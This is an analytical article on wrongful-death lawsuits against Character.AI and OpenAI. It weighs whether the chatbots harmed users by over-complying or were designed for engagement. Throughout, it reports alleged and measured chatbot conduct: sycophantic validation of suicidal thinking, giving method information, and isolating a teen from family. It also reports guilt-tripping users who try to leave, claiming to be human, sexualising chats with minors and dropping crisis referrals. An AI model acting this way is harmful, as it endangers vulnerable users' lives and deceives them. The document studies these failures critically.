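# Whether chatbot wrongful-death cases show over-serving users or serving developers' engagement interests

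## The lawsuits and the disagreement about whom the chatbots served

In chatbot wrongful-death lawsuits, relatives claim that conversations with an AI chatbot helped cause a person's death. Families have mainly sued two developers, Character Technologies and OpenAI. Character Technologies makes Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters. It is a companion chatbot, meaning one that plays a persistent character, friend or partner. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. Most of the deaths are suicides, and several of the dead were teenagers. Anyone in the United States who is considering suicide can call or text 988 at any hour, and people elsewhere can call their local emergency number.

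People who agree that a chatbot gave harmful replies can still disagree about why it gave them. On the over-serving reading, the chatbot did harm by following a distressed user's expressed wishes too faithfully. An expressed wish is what the user asks for or says they want in the conversation, and in a crisis it can differ from what is good for them. On the engagement reading, the chatbot did harm because the developer designed or trained it to prolong use for the developer's own benefit. Engagement is a business measure of how often, how long and how regularly people use a product. If the over-serving reading is right, the developer has to train its system to recognize when not to comply. That training won't work for long under the engagement reading unless the company also changes what it measures and rewards.

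Developers build a chatbot by training a language model on text to predict what comes next. They then train it further with a reward signal, a score that makes some replies more likely than others and is often based on people's ratings of sample replies. They also give it written instructions, both general rules of conduct (OpenAI publishes its own as the Model Spec, first issued in May 2024) and hidden text placed before each conversation. The reply a user sees depends on all of this, on what the user has typed so far, and on safeguards, which are rules, training or filters meant to stop harmful replies or direct a user to help. A bad reply can therefore have several causes, and a transcript alone rarely shows which ones produced it.

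### The cases in order

Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had been using Character.AI. She named Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and its parent company, Alphabet. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists her claims, which included product liability, negligence, wrongful death, and violation of Florida's law on deceptive trade practices. Her lawyers later described the case as the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company, in the filings that led to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

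In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Florida, let the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims go forward. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the court treated the chatbot as a product for those claims because Garcia's allegations concerned specific design features. But Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes whether the chatbot is a product as still an open question. The two accounts may mean much the same thing, since a judge at that stage decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

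Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI on 26 August 2025, in San Francisco, and amended their complaint on 22 October. Their son Adam, 16, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to their law firm's summary of the complaint (Edelson, 2026), the Raines allege that GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, fostered Adam's psychological dependence on it, validated his suicidal thinking, discouraged him from confiding in his family and eventually gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denies the allegations and blames Adam's misuse of ChatGPT.

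Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Four of them had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the central accusation was that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or welfare. The other three plaintiffs, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, survived and claim that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. Their suits concern injury rather than death, but they bear on the same question because these plaintiffs can testify about what they wanted from the conversations.

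Litigating eight similar cases separately in two counties would have meant deposing the same OpenAI employees repeatedly. On 14 November 2025, the lawyers behind the seven new suits asked California's Judicial Council to coordinate them with the Raine case, which would let one judge handle shared questions and pretrial work without merging the cases or requiring a single trial. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the executor for a woman whose son killed her. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it after a hearing on 30 January 2026, and his order of 3 February placed twelve suits in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted thirteen. The extra one is probably *Knowlton v. OpenAI*, which Murphy left out because he had no proof that its lawyers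 had given proper notice. He also paused most activity in the twelve coordinated suits until a permanent coordination judge took over.

First County Bank's case is one of two lawsuits over the same deaths. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The bank sued in state court for Adams's estate, and Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court on 29 December 2025. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, not to let the federal case run alongside the state one, but he refused on 13 April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as saying that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. Adams's death is also hard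 to reconcile with the over-serving reading as it is usually put, because she was not the user but suffered the consequences of whatever ChatGPT did to please her son.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The same month, a Canadian mother sued the company over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). On 1 July, a California man with bipolar disorder claimed that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Berg, 2026, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). By late July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

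On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that, with Florida's suit, nine state governments are pressing overlapping claims in nine court systems. Four private suits reached San Francisco on the same day. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died on 22 April 2026.

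Another 2026 suit concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy whose death was neither a suicide nor a killing. Her parents allege that ChatGPT coached her off her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued.

The table lists ten of the deaths. The coordinated proceeding includes others.

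| Person | Age | Product | Suit filed | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III | 14 | Character.AI | October 2024 | Settled before any ruling on the merits |
| Adam Raine | 16 | ChatGPT | 26 August 2025 | In Proceeding No. 5431 |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | ChatGPT | 6 November 2025 | In Proceeding No. 5431 |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | ChatGPT | 6 November 2025 | In Proceeding No. 5431 |
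| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 (court papers conflict) | ChatGPT | 6 November 2025 | In Proceeding No. 5431 |
| Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | ChatGPT | 6 November 2025 | In Proceeding No. 5431 |
| Suzanne Adams (killed by her son) | Adult | ChatGPT, used by her son | December 2025 | In Proceeding No. 5431 |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Adult | ChatGPT | 29 December 2025 | Separate federal suit, allowed to continue in April 2026 |
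| Bowen Wan (epilepsy) | 31 | ChatGPT | 2026 | Joining Proceeding No. 5431 |
| Mathias Habib | 15 | ChatGPT | 14 October 2026 | Counted in Proceeding No. 5431 |

### Where the litigation stood in December 2026

On 1 December, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported the latest count, 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman. The Focal is a small local outlet, and its article seems to follow one that KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, published the same day. The number is plausible given the two dozen suits in July, but it does not come from the court.

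The main legal question at that point was whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law and leave the families to rely on negligence and other claims. The families answer that product liability law applies because they are suing over design choices.

Conway ruled in 2025 that Garcia's claims could proceed. Murphy ruled in February 2026 that the California cases belonged together, and Seeborg ruled in April that the federal case need not wait for the state one. None of them decided whether a chatbot caused a death or whether a developer designed one to hold distressed users' attention. Press coverage lags behind a docket this large, so a later ruling by Schulman could have changed this.

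### Who holds each reading

The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that the chatbots served developers' interest in engagement. Their November 2025 petition to the Judicial Council alleged that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency through a memory that stores intimate personal details, human-like mannerisms that convey empathy, heightened sycophancy, a push to continue the conversation, and availability at all hours. When it announced the October 2026 suits, Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations behind the litigation, described ChatGPT as "designed to maximize engagement". Its director, Meetali Jain, alleged that the models exploit individual vulnerabilities to keep users talking.

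State attorneys general make a similar argument, but it is secondary to their main allegation that OpenAI told parents and the public its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency.

Several accusations in these complaints are consistent with the engagement reading but do not prove it. A company that releases a model too early to beat a rival is putting its own interests first, but it need not be trying to lengthen anyone's conversations. The same is true of thin safety testing and a failure to warn parents. Even if all these charges were true, OpenAI would look careless and perhaps reckless, but the claim that it built ChatGPT to hold people's attention would still need separate evidence.

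No party appears to argue the over-serving reading under that name. The plaintiffs gain little from saying that the developer tried to be helpful and overdid it, and OpenAI gains even less from conceding that its system did harm by obliging people. So the view has to be pieced together from statements that come close to it.

The closest statement of the over-serving reading is the National Law Review's explanation of "sycophantic design", a phrase used in the complaints. It says the phrase criticises systems that developers optimise to please and validate users, so that vulnerable people hear what they want to hear instead of what they need to hear. But the petitioners list sycophancy among the features that foster dependency, so the same behaviour serves as evidence for both readings. Which reading is right depends on whether the developer trained the model to flatter because users like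 flattery or because flattered users come back.

Wan's parents make a similar argument on different grounds. Their lawyers point out that the Model Spec treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule that no user can override, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. They are in effect complaining that OpenAI put a user's wishes ahead of her welfare, and that complaint doesn't depend on any claim about engagement.

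OpenAI's defence in the Raine case also leans towards the over-serving reading, though the company would not accept that label. OpenAI argues that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT and tried to get around its guardrails, which locates the cause in what he asked for. But on the over-serving reading, the system was at fault for not holding firm against a boy in crisis, whereas OpenAI treats his persistence as a reason the company is not responsible for the harm.

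Habib's family alleges that ChatGPT both led him and did what he asked in one set of conversations. They say it steered him, without prompting, from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius towards nihilism. They also allege that on the night he died, he asked ChatGPT to help him schedule a post to appear after his death, and it did.

A court may never have to decide whether the chatbots over-served users or served developers' engagement interests. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to show that a product was defective and caused harm, whatever the maker's motive. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, describes the Raines' claim that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. A jury could accept that claim without deciding whether OpenAI wanted Adam to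 keep typing. Motive matters more when a jury considers punitive damages, and it matters a great deal to anyone deciding what developers ought to change.

### How much each kind of document proves

Most of what the public knows about these deaths comes from complaints, which set out the plaintiffs' allegations and prove nothing by themselves. The next stage, when a defendant argues that the case should end at once, confuses many readers. In Rulings.law's *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), an unrelated suit, a California judge explained that the court must accept the plaintiff's facts as true for the moment and leave for later whether evidence supports them. The federal court in Florida applied much the same standard to Garcia's complaint. A ruling that lets a chatbot case proceed is therefore not a finding about what the chatbot did.

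Motions and petitions deserve similar caution. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court*, which posted the coordination petition, warned that such a document is by nature partisan. The petition also gives Joshua Enneking's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another, and in one passage it dates the Raine suit to August 2026, nine months after the petition itself. These errors don't affect the main allegations, but they are a reason not to treat details in such filings as settled.

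The answer, the defendant's formal reply to the complaint, is no more proof than the complaint is. Its denials only state the defendant's position, so OpenAI's denial that it caused Adam Raine's death carries about the same weight as his parents' claim that it did. Admissions in the answer are more useful, because a fact that both sides accept is no longer in dispute.

Chat logs are the best evidence of what the user asked for and what the system replied, because they record the exchange itself. But readers can't tell from a log why the model produced a given reply, or what the company hoped for when it trained the model. When a party files a log under seal, the judge and the lawyers can read all of it, while the public sees only the passages that one side chose to quote. Both sides can quote accurately even though the family will pick the worst replies and the company will pick the referrals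 to crisis lines.

Company posts and press statements are unsworn, and lawyers and communications staff review them before release, so they are most credible when they run against the company's interest. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that its safety measures could "degrade" in long conversations, which a company has little reason to volunteer if it isn't true. The same article reports OpenAI's statement that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support, but this stated aim doesn't show how well the training works.

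Second-hand reports of official findings are weaker evidence than they first appear. Mathias Habib's family says a police investigation found no history of mental illness or family conflict and named long exposure to personalised philosophical discussions with an AI as a contributing factor, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If the police report does contain these findings, it would be among the few independent documents in any of these cases. Until someone publishes it, they remain part of the family's account.

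Sworn documents are the strongest evidence a witness produces. A person who signs a declaration or answers questions in a deposition risks prosecution for lying, and the other side's lawyers can challenge a deposition answer immediately. These documents usually emerge in discovery, when each side must hand over documents and give sworn testimony. Discovery also brings out internal records that nobody wrote with a lawsuit in mind. Proof of the engagement reading would have to come from discovery, because it depends on what people at the company knew and wanted when they made particular decisions about training and design. The petitioners expected to depose at least 20 of OpenAI's corporate staff and to collect terabytes of records. They also expected elaborate protective orders, which often keep such material from the public until a trial, and sometimes after one.

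## How the two readings can be told apart

Internal records would show a developer's motive most directly, but chat logs can already narrow the possibilities if a reader sorts the replies by whether they served the user's expressed wish, the user's welfare (what is good for them, whatever they ask for) or the developer's gain. Discussions of AI ethics often treat the wish and the welfare as one thing. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes alignment as a relationship between an AI system, its user, its developer and society, and lists six ways a system can favour one of these at another's expense. One of them, favouring the developer at the user's expense, is close to the engagement reading. Over-serving is not on the list, because it satisfies the user's wish at the expense of the same user's welfare.

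### Sorting replies by what they serve

Each reply may or may not serve each of the three interests, which gives eight combinations. The table below counts only prolonged use as the developer's gain, because that is the gain the engagement reading concerns. Developers also gain from avoiding lawsuits, and a crisis referral serves that interest well. If the over-serving reading is right, we would expect the chatbot to grant the request whether or not use continues. If the engagement reading is right, we would expect it to prolong use whether or not the user wants that. The predictions therefore differ only where the "grants the wish" and "prolongs use" columns disagree. The examples in the table are invented.

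| Grants the wish | Serves welfare | Prolongs use | Example | Do the readings predict different replies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The user asks for help with a farewell message. The chatbot writes it and lets the conversation end. | **Yes:** favours over-serving |
| No | No | Yes | The user says goodnight. The chatbot makes them feel guilty about leaving. | **Yes:** favours engagement |
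| Yes | Yes | No | The user asks how to reach a counsellor. The chatbot explains, and the user leaves to call. | **Yes:** fits an obliging chatbot better, but does no harm |
| No | Yes | Yes | The user wants to log off. The chatbot keeps them talking until a relative arrives. | **Yes:** fits engagement better, but so does a clinical motive |
| Yes | No | Yes | The user asks the chatbot to stop mentioning helplines and keep talking. It agrees. | No: both predict it |
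| Yes | Yes | Yes | The user asks for company on a bad evening, feels calmer and comes back the next day. | No: both predict it |
| No | Yes | No | The chatbot refuses to give method information, and the user leaves to call a crisis line. | No: neither predicts it |
| No | No | No | The chatbot cuts off a user who wanted to talk and offers nothing else. | No: neither predicts it |

A chatbot that helps with a farewell message and lets the conversation end has done what the user asked and gained no further use from it. If the reply also makes a death more likely, the developer may lose a user permanently. Such a reply favours the over-serving reading but does not rule out the engagement reading, which concerns training and design across millions of conversations and does not require the system to weigh one person's future use. If a developer rewarded agreement because agreeable replies bring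 most people back, the same habit would appear in the rare conversation where agreeing is disastrous.

There is better evidence about chatbots that discourage users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used GPT-4o to play a user on the six most-downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and in 37% of 1,200 farewells the app replied with one of six manipulative tactics, such as a guilt appeal or a hint at something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased use after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment, which a theory that the chatbot pleases people too much can't explain.

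The 37% covers six apps together, so it isn't a rate for Character.AI, and the team did not test ChatGPT or simulate users in crisis. An audit of replies also can't show who wanted the chatbot to give them. A character that imitates a needy partner from fiction might plead in much the same words without any instruction to keep people online. The test also has limited reach. In the three sets of conversations that De Freitas and his co-authors checked, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained an explicit farewell. If a log contains no such plea, the user may just have left without saying goodbye.

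### Why pleasing and retaining overlap

Many of the disputed replies both give users what they want and prolong use, and the plaintiffs' lawyers tend to plead the two together. In *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for sycophantic conversation in order "to keep the user hooked and engaged". *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an academic paper, likewise presents engagement as the intent and validation as the means. Some people in its focus groups could recognise flattery and still felt drawn to it.

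People come back to products that please them, so a company that tries to please its users will usually retain them too. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots commonly combine pleasing users with retaining them. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, and in every conversation the chatbot recommended outside help. The user then declined up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the recommendation after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. All but the three that were most persistent in recommending help offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies after a refusal.

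Under either reading, we would expect a chatbot to accept a user's refusal and stay in the conversation, since this both grants the user's wish and prolongs use. The chatbots that gave up sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order). This could reflect cultivated dependence, which would fit the engagement reading, or compliance, which would fit the over-serving reading, since the user had just asked the chatbot to take that role. Newer versions gave up sooner in all five product lines that the team could compare, but the team writes that its data can't show why. The team also used the models without the hidden instructions that a consumer app may add.

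*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why longer use can be a sign of user welfare and where that link fails. It models an online platform that shows a user one item after another. The platform aims only for the user's welfare but can observe only how long people stay. The user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it and take time from the rest of the user's life. If the reflective self made every decision, longer sessions would mean a higher q and a happier user, and the platform would be right to aim for them.

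This no longer holds once the impulsive self is included. Each item appeals to that self with probability p, and when it does, the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. On these assumptions, a person who has had enough still goes through p/(1 − p) more items on average, which is one item if p is 0.5 and nine if p is 0.9. Sessions can therefore lengthen because q rose, which is good for the user, or because p rose, which by itself is bad. Kleinberg and his co-authors compare the platform to a party host who may have entirely good intentions and keeps refilling the crisps because the guests keep eating them.

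This limits what companies and courts can learn from an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. If a more flattering version of a chatbot produced longer sessions, users might have been pleased with it or hooked on it. The model concerns feeds of posts and videos, which differ somewhat from a chatbot that writes each reply for one person, but session length is just as ambiguous for chatbots. To tell which explanation is right, a company needs other data, such as whether users were later glad of the time they had spent.

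### Momentary and considered wishes

The over-serving reading assumes that giving people what they want can be bad for them. A simple present desire theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, rules this out because it holds that people are better off to the extent that their current desires are fulfilled. It implies that a chatbot would benefit a person in crisis by granting their wishes, which is a good reason to look for another theory.

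Philosophers have revised the desire theory of well-being in several ways. A comprehensive theory adds up satisfied desires over a whole life. Derek Parfit objects with the case of a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a powerful craving every morning, which taking the drug satisfies. On the comprehensive theory, this addiction would make a person's life much better. A global theory therefore gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole, including the desire not to be an addict. An informed desire theory asks what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Parfit's case is also a problem for developers, because a company could create a craving for its product and then truthfully say that it gives users what they ask for.

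Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, distinguishes strong but brief desires, like a driver's urge to shout at another motorist, from moderate ones that last for years, like the wish to finish a book. He argues that how much fulfilling a desire affects a person's well-being should depend on both its average strength and how long they hold it, so that a strong desire that lasts one evening doesn't outweigh a steady one.

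According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide, suicidal impulses are often transient and pass on their own, and suicidal people are often ambivalent, hoping that someone will step in. If so, a user in crisis may hold two conflicting wishes and type only one of them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) draws a similar distinction between the preferences people's behaviour reveals and those they would have if rational and informed, and treats revealed preferences as a very weak proxy for happiness or autonomy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise proposes using preferences as evidence of what someone values, not as the target of alignment.

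*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) uses this to explain what went wrong with chatbots, and its explanation is close to the over-serving reading. In its account, developers optimised for what users prefer in the moment, so their systems learned to validate and comply even when that serves users badly later. The paper proposes that chatbots push back but let users override them. That seems right for career advice. In a suicidal crisis, though, an override would restore the original fault, because the people most likely to use it are those whose wishes in the moment are the problem.

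Developers should still take what users say into account. In *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Michael Cholbi warns that even experts predict suicidal behaviour poorly, and that measures people consent to appear to work better than measures imposed on them. But he is criticising interventions such as compulsory hospitalisation. According to the encyclopedia's entry on suicide, pleading with someone or recommending counselling needs little justification because neither is coercive. Similarly, a chatbot does not restrain users by withholding information about suicide methods or mentioning a helpline again. Cholbi's argument applies more strongly to a company that would call the police on a user.

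A reader sorting a chat log may therefore find that the user expressed two conflicting wishes. For example, someone might write during a calmer week that they want help staying safe, then later tell the chatbot to drop the subject. If the chatbot drops it, it follows the later wish too faithfully and ignores the earlier one.

### Intended and incidental engagement

A design can raise engagement even if nobody intended it to. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that training on human approval produces sycophancy whatever the developer's revenue model, and that a business dependent on attention and retention has a further reason to encourage it. If he is right, a chatbot's flattery is weak evidence that its developer wanted longer sessions. The audit by Nepal and colleagues weakly supports this. It found no reliable difference in persistence between open-weight models,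 which people can run on their own machines, and the companies' flagship models. But firms that release open-weight models often sell chat services too, so the comparison does little to isolate the effect of an engagement motive.

Lange also distinguishes between the signals a developer might optimise. Optimising for signals of real benefit to the user creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction scores measure benefit only imperfectly, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes a question of loyalty if the developer learns that the scores are misleading and leaves the fault in place because fixing it would reduce engagement. From that decision onward, the engagement reading would be true of the product, even if it was false at release.

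Retention targets directly create a conflict of interest. Lange argues that this conflict is wrong even if no one intends or suffers harm, just as a trustee may not invest a client's money in a venture the trustee profits from, even if the venture does well. This argument concerns what developers owe their users, so it could be correct without showing what caused a particular reply.

An internal target for daily use would not by itself prove the engagement reading, because the platform in Kleinberg's model pursues engagement believing that it measures welfare. Records from times when the company saw engagement and welfare diverge are more informative. If they show that staff knew a version kept people longer but left them worse off, and released it to get the longer sessions, that is strong evidence for the engagement reading. A decision to accept shorter sessions for the users' sake would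 be evidence against it.

The Raine family's lawyers have moved towards the stronger claim. TIME (2025) reported that their October amendment changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. Jay Edelson, one of the lawyers, alleges that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT worked to displace Adam's real-life ties "in the pursuit of deeper engagement". That wording attributes the aim to the software, so to establish intent, the family would have to show that people at OpenAI had that aim.

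### Explanations that fit neither reading

At least three other causes could produce the same harmful replies, and any of them could operate alongside over-serving or a pursuit of engagement.

A harmful reply may also result from a failed safeguard. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Such a failure needs no motive and should look erratic, with the chatbot refusing a request early on but granting it hours later, or catching one phrasing and missing another. Over-serving should depend on how hard the user insists, so a model that gives in after three firm requests in a short chat is better evidence of it than one that gives in only after hundreds of messages. The two can be tested separately by varying the length of the conversation while holding the user's pressure constant. Even a proven safeguard failure would explain only how the harmful reply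 got through, leaving the model's inclination to write it unexplained.

The plaintiffs also raise another possible explanation, a rushed launch. In August 2025 Edelson told Fortune that the Raine case would put on trial whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race. Jacob Irwin, who survived, alleges in his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) both that OpenAI cut safety testing short and that it designed ChatGPT to be addictive. A company can rush a launch without wanting longer conversations, so haste needs its own evidence, such as skipped tests, an earlier launch date and staff objections about time. Haste should also produce a range of unrelated faults in the same release, while a design for engagement should produce faults that mostly lengthen use.

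The remaining possibility is that someone judged on clinical grounds that a chatbot should not cut off a person in crisis. Interviewees in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) experienced refusals as a sudden withdrawal of support, and one mental health professional expected a user who felt hopeless to conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, a viewpoint article with no new data, Ni and Yang (2025) argue that an abrupt refusal can feel like rejection and discourage people from seeking help elsewhere. They propose a staged handover in which the chatbot acknowledges the distress, explains its limits, offers a choice of safe next steps and helps the user plan a call or message to someone.

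According to Fortune, the Raine family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were and did not end them, putting session length before safety. But Ni and Yang would recommend staying in the conversation. Their sample script ends with a line about looking forward to the user's return, so an invitation to come back isn't enough to show an engagement motive.

The chatbot's behavior while it stays in the conversation is more telling. If its persistence has a clinical motive, it should ask about safety, persist more as the danger grows, repeatedly try to bring in another person, and never give method information. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested only partly fit this description. They were much more likely to bring up outside help again after a user stated an intent to act than after a user expressed a passive wish to be dead (an odds ratio of about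 10), but they persisted through only 1.26 more refusals. Of 8,818 replies urging the user to seek help, 2% asked what was stopping them. For the older models in the lawsuits, the best evidence of a clinical motive would be advice from clinicians that OpenAI or Character Technologies received and followed before the deaths.

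## Companion role-play in the Character.AI cases

Judging whom a reply served is harder on Character.AI than on a general-purpose assistant, because much of what users type there is dialogue in a story. When a user tells an invented character "I can't go on", the words may express the user's own despair or belong to the part they are playing, and the model receives the same text either way. A chatbot that stays in its role can therefore follow the story faithfully while failing to help a user who is in real distress.

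### How the app produces a character

Users can pick an existing character or make one. Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), which opened Megan Garcia's case, describes the fields a maker fills in: a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting, and a longer "definition," usually sample dialogue. Users can also write a persona, which describes the part they are playing. The maker writes the character's greeting, and the company's language model writes everything the character says after that. Makers never see what their characters tell other people.

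Users can ask for a different version of a reply, or rewrite it themselves, in which case the word "edited" appears below it. The model continues the story from whichever version they keep. A user who discards cold replies and keeps warm ones steers the character towards warmth without asking for it, so the over-serving reading has more support here than in ordinary chat.

Garcia's lawyers argue that makers have mostly illusory control over their characters. In June 2024, a tester registered as a 13-year-old made three characters, barring one from romance, one from telling stories and one from swearing. The first became romantic within a few exchanges, the second told a story on request, and the third listed swear words when asked. In the last two tests, the model's replies followed the user's requests over the character's definition. The lawyers attribute this to a model optimised for helpfulness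 and call it sycophancy, which is close to the over-serving reading, although their complaint mostly argues for the engagement reading. They attribute the unwanted romance to training text full of sexual material, which fits neither reading.

Other features are harder to explain as attempts to help users. The app showed animated dots as if someone were typing, characters wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", and many insisted they were real people when users asked. The complaint alleges that the company chose these features because they increase use of the product. Garcia (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that chatbot companies had designed their products "to hook our children". People who enjoy immersive stories also want some of these features. But a character that claims to be human when a user sincerely asks keeps up the fiction instead of telling the user the truth.

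Character Technologies had no obvious way to profit from longer conversations. The app was free, and a $9.99 monthly subscription mainly bought faster replies, early access to new features and a way past the waiting room. The complaint estimates that the service cost $30 million a month to run, while about 139,000 subscribers would have brought in roughly $1.4 million. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore argue that the company benefited from the data, because conversations helped train the model and so made the company valuable to Google. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the model and hire the founders. On this theory, the company benefits from keeping even a teenager who never pays. The complaint alleges much of this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for allegations they think are true but cannot yet prove.

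### Sewell Setzer's ten months on the app

Sewell downloaded Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his 14th birthday, according to the complaint. App stores then listed it as suitable from age 12. He took names from the Targaryen family in *Game of Thrones* and talked mostly to characters based on that family, especially Daenerys, whom he called Dany. At this stage the chatbot's replies continued a fiction he had chosen. He also talked to characters presented as therapists. The complaint alleges that the app recommended these characters more often than most others, so he may not have sought them out.

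The complaint also alleges that characters began sexual role-play with him even though he had mentioned his age in chats. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) reproduces one exchange from the amended complaint. Sewell sets the scene by greeting a character as his aunt, and the character is the first to make it romantic. The company's responsibility doesn't depend on who started the scene, because a product open to children should not continue it in either case.

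A test by Garcia's lawyers supports the same conclusion. In August 2024 the app recommended a character to an account that gave the user's age as 13, and the character made the conversation sexual. The character wrote 4,135 words and the tester wrote 80. The lawyers had a stake in the result, but the tester wrote so little that it is hard to argue the user had asked for the sexual content. The unrequested advance could still have come from the training text rather than from any plan to keep people online.

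By May or June 2023 Sewell had become withdrawn, and he left his school basketball team. When his parents took his phone, he looked for old devices to use instead. Late that year he began paying for the subscription with the card he used for school vending machines. A therapist saw him five times in November and December and diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and suspected social media.

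His journal contains evidence of both enjoyment and compulsion. In one entry, he listed not being lonely and his experiences with Daenerys among the things he was grateful for. In another, he wrote that he could not go a day without the character, and that they both "get really depressed and go crazy" when apart. In Kleinberg and his co-authors' model, the first entry suggests that his reflective self valued the time he spent with the character, and the second suggests that he had lost control of that time. Neither entry shows what the company intended, and the subscription is consistent with both enjoyment and compulsion.

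The conversations about suicide vary more than either side's summary of them. In one, Sewell promises to keep living "just for you, Dany" and asks the character not to hurt itself either, which suggests that it had just asked the same of him. The character then asks him to promise also to stay faithful and ignore other women's interest. It had briefly supported his welfare, but then it encouraged his attachment by asking for exclusivity, which nothing he had written in the passage called for. The demand fits the role of a jealous queen but would also suit a company that wanted no competition for a boy's time, so it supports the engagement reading without ruling out fidelity to the role.

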